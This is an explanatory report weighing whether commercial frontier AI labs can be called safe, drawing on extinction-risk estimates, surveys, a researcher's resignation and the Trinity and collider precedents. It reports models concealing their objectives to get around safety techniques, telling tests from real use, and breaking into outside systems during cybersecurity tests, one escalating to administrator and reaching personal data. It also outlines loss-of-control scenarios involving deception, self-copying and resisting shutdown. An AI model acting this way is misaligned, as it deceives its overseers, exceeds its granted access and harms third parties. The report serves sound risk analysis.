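# Can a commercial frontier AI lab be called safe if its technology might cause human extinction?

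## What the question asks and what "safe" can mean

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude; OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models that Google sells. Businesses also pay to build these models into their own software or to use them as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing code, with little supervision. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December it had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

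Some of the people who run these companies also warn that AI might kill everyone. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). "Existential" here covers extinction and any disaster from which humanity could never recover. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Any company that sells shares to the public in the US must disclose what might go wrong, and its lawyers have good reason to list too much, so the filing alone is weak evidence of how likely the disaster is. But people who run these companies gave such warnings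 before the filing, when no securities rule required them to.

The concern became public and shared on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

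Many signers of the 2023 statement had not signed an earlier open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Altman had said that letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The 2023 statement contains no call for a pause, no probability and no date, so the head of a lab could sign it and continue training models. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is one response to that position. A narrower response is to ask whether such a company can be called safe, leaving aside whether its product should exist.

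### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what that person wants. People worry most that a model explaining expert laboratory work could help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. It remains hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still limits novices.

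Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It usually starts from misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance, since the developers can notice it and switch the system off. It becomes dangerous when a system can deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist a shutdown, abilities listed in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems which then do the same, could produce these abilities faster than people can study them.

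The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that its models had got better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. It also told them that its ability to measure the models' alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan).

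People use the phrase "loss of control" for events of very different severity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot bypassing one of its own restrictions technically counts. It describes a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research that runs from contained deviations, through severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty, to permanent loss. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the term for situations where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and adds that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive on the margins of a world it no longer runs. So an estimate for loss of control is not an estimate for extinction. Someone who gives permanent loss a 30% chance, and thinks one such loss in three would kill everybody, puts the extinction risk by this route at 10%.

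### A safe product, a safe company, a safe world

A product is safe if people can use it, as the company sells it today, with little chance of serious harm to themselves or anyone else. A company is safe only if everything it does carries a similarly low risk, including its unreleased models, the tests it runs on them, the work it has them do in-house, and the systems its research is leading towards. A world with several competing companies is safe only if their combined risk is low.

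Anthropic shows how an AI lab's product can be safe even if the lab is not. A customer who asks Claude to tidy up a job application gets a better letter, and nobody is hurt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agrees that the risk from current models is low. He also puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, because he fears superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that arises from recursive self-improvement, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. The two estimates are consistent because the first covers what customers have now and the second covers what Anthropic or a rival may build later. If he is right about both, Anthropic offers a safe chatbot while helping to create a very large danger, which customers could not detect from their experience with the chatbot, however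 good.

Some of the danger could arise without any customer. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. The company warned in its filing, as Nolan reported, that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It has already had smaller accidents in-house. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. The intrusion was far from a catastrophe, but a review of only customers' use of Claude would have missed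 it.

The world faces more risk than any one company creates, partly because the risks add up. Suppose ten companies each hold their extinction risk to 1% over a decade, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. To keep the total below 1%, each company would have to hold its risk to about 0.1%. In practice the risks are not independent, because a company that speeds up may push its rivals to speed up too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pace of development that can lead companies to put speed ahead of risk management.

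### Absolute and relative safety

A company is safe in the absolute sense if its risk is below a fixed limit, whatever other companies do. That limit can be above zero. People call flying safe even though aircraft crash, because engineers keep the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing very small (in US aviation, one in a billion per flight-hour). Setting such a limit requires specifying a harm, a probability, and a period or unit of use.

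Relative safety means that a company poses less risk than other companies do, or that the world faces less risk with the company than without it. A driver who goes through a village at 140 kilometres an hour is safer than one who does it at 180, but nobody would call either of them safe. The two comparisons can give different answers. The most careful lab in the field might still leave the world at greater risk than if it had never opened, for example because its success drew money and competitors to the field. Another lab might pose a large risk itself but lower the total by teaching its rivals better methods.

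Frontier AI companies tend to define safety in relative terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares their practice with that of older industries, where a regulator or standard typically sets the acceptable level of harm and engineers check a design against it. Many AI developers instead use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. They disagree on the baseline, which may be what an unaided human can do, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own last model or a competitor's current one.

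Comparing new systems with existing ones is an established practice in safety work. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works tolerably well when the state of the art is a railway with a long record, but in AI the baseline moves. If every new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that it can encourage a false sense of safety, especially when companies measure themselves against one another.

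### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against calling any commercial frontier lab safe is short:

1. A safe company keeps the extinction risk it creates below some limit.
2. Informed estimates for commercial frontier labs lie far above any plausible limit.
3. So none of these labs is safe, though some may be safer than others.

This report uses "safe" in its absolute sense and "safer" in its relative one. The argument works without an exact limit on acceptable risk, as long as any limit a reasonable person would propose is far below the estimates. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The argument also allows for differences between labs. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,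 credits the less reckless companies for being less reckless but still judges that they fail, because they are "very visibly not on top of the challenges".

The conclusion is about whether a company can be called safe, and it leaves open what a company should do if it can't. *A frontier AI company should shut down* goes much further. It answers the objection that the most careful company would then do no more safety research by suggesting that such a company could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. A reader can reject that advice and still accept the whole argument above.

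One can resist it in four ways: by disputing the estimates, the limit, or any one company's share of the risk, or by arguing that the benefits can outweigh the risk.

Critics of the estimates often question the motives behind them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's power, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the whole idea a story that the industry has imposed. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check an estimate more carefully, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong, and Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement as university professors. Even if an estimate of 10% is a hundred times too high, the risk is still one in a thousand, or an expected eight million deaths in a population of eight billion. A critic who wants to defend calling the lab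 "safe" therefore has to show that the risk is close to zero.

Axios explains that people inside a lab may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, and the true hazard might be nothing. This probably helps the companies less than it seems to. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* distinguishes an 80% chance that a system is safe from being able to be very confident of its safety in the 80% of cases where it is safe, which is much harder. A company whose system happens to be harmless, but which cannot tell that system from a dangerous one, has been lucky so far and has no grounds for calling itself safe.

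The figures in aviation rest on long experience with machines that fail one at a time, and nobody can collect statistics on extinction, so any particular number for AI is somewhat arbitrary. That is a reason to dispute a specific limit, but a weaker reason to have no limit or to set one as high as 10%. Someone who disputes the limit still has to say how large a chance of everyone's death a private company may create, and defend that answer to the people who would die.

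The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "the extinction risk it creates", because Hubinger's figure covers AI as a whole, not Anthropic alone. Dividing the risk among the labs doesn't make them safe, since a 10% risk shared equally among five companies leaves each with 2%. They might count as safe if we instead measured how much each lab's existence changes the total risk. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this reasoning, a careful lab might add no risk or even reduce it, though it creates a great deal when measured by what its own systems might do. A factory that poisons a river is still responsible for the harm even if a dirtier firm wanted the site, although the people downstream may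 be better off with the cleaner one.

People who defend the labs by pointing to AI's benefits concede more than those who give the other replies. AI already helps in healthcare, scientific research and education, and a much more capable system might do far more. Some companies' safety rules weigh risks against benefits, though Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, where many of the harms are hard to measure. Even if the benefits outweighed the risks, that would show that the risk was worth taking, not that the labs were safe. A firefighter who goes into a burning house to save a child may be right to go in, but is not safe. The firefighter also chose to take the risk, while most of the people a frontier lab puts at risk had no choice.

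## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the risk estimates of people in the labs

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

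Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was too weak for the pressure on it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

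Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave them up. He kept his OpenAI shares and therefore still has a financial tie to the industry, though it is hard to see how accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would raise the share price.

Some journalists thought Coxon had said too little. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he named no project to cancel, published no documents and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic". They are right about the posts, which contain no evidence that either company broke a rule or hid an accident. Taken alone, the posts show only what one researcher thought his colleagues believed.

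### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, and in the same reply gave his estimate of more than 10%. He credited the company with a sincere effort but added that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, as Axios quoted him. This admission matters more to the question of safety than his estimate, which is a guess about the future, because Hubinger is well placed to know whether the company has a plan now.

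Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

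Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's posts. Axios quoted him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", and then "most people could die". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of this happening "in the very near term". This is a slightly different disaster from the one Hubinger described.

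Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon called for slower development of frontier models. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down. Yet Nolan reported that on the day of the resignation, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

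Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views within two days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, and warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem plausible. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon's is true.

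Better evidence that Coxon was not an isolated dissident had appeared in July, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and several founders of Anthropic. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures.

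Like the 2023 statement, the letter gives no probability and does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It does not mention extinction. But the signers say that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow all of them together. If they are right, a lab's good intentions offer weak protection, because by its own leaders' account the lab might be unable to act on them.

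### Different numbers for different disasters

People in the field call such estimates p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Some use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The table below gives the wording of each estimate where it is known. The figures for Hinton, Musk and Amodei come from Axios, Bengio's from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Christiano's from Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

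| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | not stated |
| Elon Musk, xAI | up to 20% | "doom", undefined | not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated |
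| Yoshua Bengio, university professor | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | not stated |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 50% | "doom", undefined | shortly after AI reaches human level |

Only Hubinger states both the harm and the period, so only his figure is an extinction risk in the full sense. People misquote Amodei's figure most often. He earlier gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". A permanent worldwide dictatorship would fit that description and leave billions of people alive. His upper figure of 25% implies an extinction risk of 10% if two in five of the disasters he has in mind would kill everyone, and 1% if one in twenty-five would.

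### Surveys and forecasting panels

Estimates from outside the companies come mainly from a survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led it four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey is sent to people who have published at the main AI conferences, and 2,778 took part in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

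The next round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to the same outcome, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research, according to Alexander. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that worry about extinction isn't confined to the labs. But the outcome included more than extinction, so a respondent who expected AI to rule over a living but powerless humanity would also have given a high figure.

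Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in one round of the survey and objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation. 87% thought that the benefits of AI matched or outweighed its risks.

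The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because a researcher may think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues show that extinction is not what most researchers think about first, which is a good reason not to present Hubinger as representative of the field. But they did not ask how likely extinction was, so their results don't show that researchers think it negligible. Only 7.6% of the people they invited responded.

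*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the newest panel. In May and June 2026, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can at least match the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the experts' median estimates are 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

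These forecasts are well below Hubinger's, even though they cover a less severe disaster and a period seven times as long. Suppose an expert accepts the 10% forecast for rapid progress and thinks one in ten such catastrophes would kill everybody. That expert would put the risk of extinction at 1% by the end of the century, while Hubinger puts it above 10% within ten years. The panel finished before the summer's accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests, and some members might answer differently now.

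By contrast, 272 experts surveyed by MIT and the University of Queensland put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios. By "catastrophic" they can hardly have meant the deaths of 800 million people. Headline estimates as far apart as 21.5% and 1% may therefore differ because they define the word differently, not because experts disagree about the risk.

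The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey that asked national security professionals whether the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the point at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, it had already reached or passed that point, though each respondent set their own limit and they may have had different percentages in mind.

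### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can check forecasts of extinction the way they can check weather forecasts, by seeing whether it rains on about ten of every hundred days given a 10% chance of rain. Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". The Forecasting Research Institute partly addresses this problem by also asking about smaller events. Its median expert gives a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The outcomes will show who is good at forecasting events of that kind, but those people might still be bad at forecasting extinction.

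Individual estimates also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. When experts with access to the same research disagree by that much, the research cannot be settling the question, and their estimates must depend heavily on their general outlook.

The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Nolan recalls that the typical respondent to Grace's 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but a 10% chance of this happening through humanity losing control of advanced AI. The second answer should have been smaller, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause such an outcome. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on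 how Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart worded the question. The difference between 5% and 10% is therefore too noisy to support an argument.

Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of about 50% before the speakers began, three times the average among AI researchers, most likely because worried people go to such events. Lab staff are self-selected too. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% will probably refuse to work at a lab, and someone who thinks it is zero has little reason to join a safety team, which is where Hubinger and Marks work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company more concerned with safety, so their recruits are probably more worried than average. But lab staff see models months before anyone else does, and an outsider who discounts their fears for bias should also give some weight to their better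 information.

The estimates are also not independent of one another. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky as early as 2013. People who have argued with each other for more than ten years and read the same essays tend to reach similar numbers, so five of them saying 10% is much weaker evidence than five strangers saying it.

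After these deductions, the percentages are nearly useless as measurements. They still show that a large share of the people who know the technology best cannot rule the disaster out, which is enough to be a problem for a lab that wants to be called safe. Grace has drawn the same lesson from her own survey. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes an interview in which she said the general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk".

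### The case for a very low risk

LeCun, who now runs the AI company AMI Labs, agrees that every figure is a wild guess but considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, whose harms come from how people use it. They think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026) gives the most developed recent statement of the sceptical case in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But Klainerman distinguishes solving a problem humans have posed from inventing the concepts needed to pose a new one. Today's systems improve at goals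 people set for them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what goal of this kind would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and sees no answer.

Klainerman applies the same thought to recursive self-improvement. AI systems can already improve parts of the process that produces them, including algorithms used in their training. He compares this with attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another, and reactions that work alone may fail when combined. He thinks an AI that improved itself indefinitely without human help would be even harder to make, because there is no example in nature to copy.

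Klainerman's argument is a serious reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, and anyone who finds it convincing should hold a much lower risk estimate than Hubinger's. It is less convincing as a reason to call the labs safe. To be dangerous, an AI system would need to deceive people, break into computers and get hold of weapons or money. Those tasks require only existing knowledge, not a discovery on the scale of general relativity. Klainerman also says that those who predict an explosion must explain how one could happen. That is a reasonable rule for a scientific debate, but in safety work the people who build a system have to show that it is safe.

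Another doubt is whether a disaster would lead to extinction. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that it would be hard to kill literally everyone. A plague that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave 800,000 survivors, more than enough to start again. This lowers any estimate of extinction in the strict sense, but it would be a weak defence of a company whose product might still kill almost everyone.

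### The marketing charge

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger wrote his reply, and many people took the reply for deliberate fear marketing. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, distinguishes three versions of the charge. The companies might be advertising, since an AI that could kill everyone would also seem able to handle office work such as invoicing. They might want to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. Or, in the version he hears most often, they might hope for rules so strict that only a few large firms could comply.

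Alexander rejects all three. He argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, citing Grace's survey, Hinton and Bengio. Some people have also risked their own money to speak freely, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who put about $2 million in shares at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. And company leaders held these fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing them in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and in 2017 he was worrying in public about an arms race between AI companies.

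Alexander adds that it would be a very stupid corporate plot. The political reaction supports him, since few companies would want their advertising to get their product banned. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which the labs are trying to build.

There is strong evidence that people in the labs sincerely believe their risk estimates, but it doesn't rule out financial motives. A person can believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors. A slowdown that froze the current ranking of companies would benefit those at the top, even if they argued for it honestly. Alexander does refute the claim that the fear was invented for profit, which is the claim critics would need to prove to dismiss the estimates altogether. Financial interest can also bias people who play down the risk, including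 LeCun, who runs an AI company too.

If the fear is sincere, the companies face a harder accusation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport takes the researchers to believe that they are building a weapon of mass destruction they probably cannot keep from going off by accident, and he says they have no interest in stopping. That last claim is unfair to Marks, who wrote that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Newport, a computer scientist, doesn't share the researchers' belief. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to do a great deal of harm even if they don't.

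Coxon wants the labs to give up agents that have hacking tools and no built-in restraints and that run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could do this with almost no loss of revenue, since most customers have no use for such agents. This may be too optimistic, because the skill that lets a model repair software also helps it break into software, and customers pay more for agents that can work alone for longer.

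Newport's complaint about the companies' conduct stands even if that remedy fails, and even if he is right that these agents cannot cause extinction on their own. A man who fires a gun into a house he believes is occupied has acted recklessly, even if the house is empty. Sceptics who put the risk near zero can say that the labs have endangered nobody, but not that a lab has been careful by its own standards when its head of alignment puts the risk above 10% and knows of no plan to remove it.

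## The Trinity test and particle colliders: earlier experiments that might have destroyed the world

Physicists have had to decide at least three times whether an experiment might kill everyone on Earth. They did so before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, and before large particle colliders started up at Brookhaven in New York in 2000 and at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008. Each time they concluded that the experiment was safe and went ahead. Their reasoning is the closest precedent for what an AI company would have to show, and other scientists have since criticized it in detail.

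### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work on the design of an atomic bomb, and Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. The heat from the first reactions might set off more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later ran the laboratory's theoretical division, did a quick calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

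Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller then worked the problem out in detail. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The region loses energy mainly because its hot electrons radiate, and since air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes instead of heating the air nearby. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed the worst case, in which any two that touched would fuse. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. In a fireball that large, the electrons would lose even more energy by colliding with light.

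Their surviving report dates from August 1946, a year after the test, though Bethe remembered the question as settled before the test. They ended the report less confidently, allowing that the fire might spread in some more complicated way and calling further work "highly desirable", as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

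The famous figure of three in a million comes from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a Sunday magazine that he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later accounts, including Horgan's, often give the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Compton's source for either figure is unclear. Konopinski and his colleagues gave no probability, and Kent finds no basis in their report for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton must have made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956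 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably said what Buck reported, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life.

Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", but he later called it "simply impossible".

If Compton did set that limit, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths (three in a million of the 2.3 billion people then alive) but no more, even in a race against Hitler. According to Buck, he said that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hubinger's 10% covers AI as a whole rather than one experiment, but it is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

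### The argument from cosmic rays

Brookhaven built its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared that a violent enough collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by a panel of four physicists (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), concluded that none of this would happen.

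Much of the evidence that RHIC was safe came from cosmic rays, particles that cross space at nearly the speed of light and have been hitting each other and everything else for billions of years. If a collision at RHIC's energy could make empty space decay, so could a cosmic-ray collision of the same energy. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe from which the effects would have reached us by now. None caused a disaster, so the chance per collision can hardly be much more than one in 10⁴⁷. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, and multiplying the two numbers gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the total chance of disaster, which is zero for any practical purpose.

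Strangelets were harder to rule out. Cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. But a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus would move fast and might break up before doing any harm, while one made by a collider's two head-on beams could be almost at rest. The evidence from the Moon therefore depends on assumptions about how strangelets form. According to Kent, the panel's bounds on the risk over RHIC's lifetime ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000.

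A group at CERN tried to close this gap by considering collisions between two cosmic rays in open space, some of which leave slow debris. If that debris included strangelets, new stars would sweep them up and then explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the group put the risk at no more than two in 100 million. This argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before they reach a star. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that CERN could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, so its physicists' agreement that RHIC was safe is some evidence that it was.

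Jaffe and colleagues based their case on theory rather than on these bounds. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, last long enough in tiny lumps, carry a negative charge and form in gold collisions, and theory gave reasons to doubt all four.

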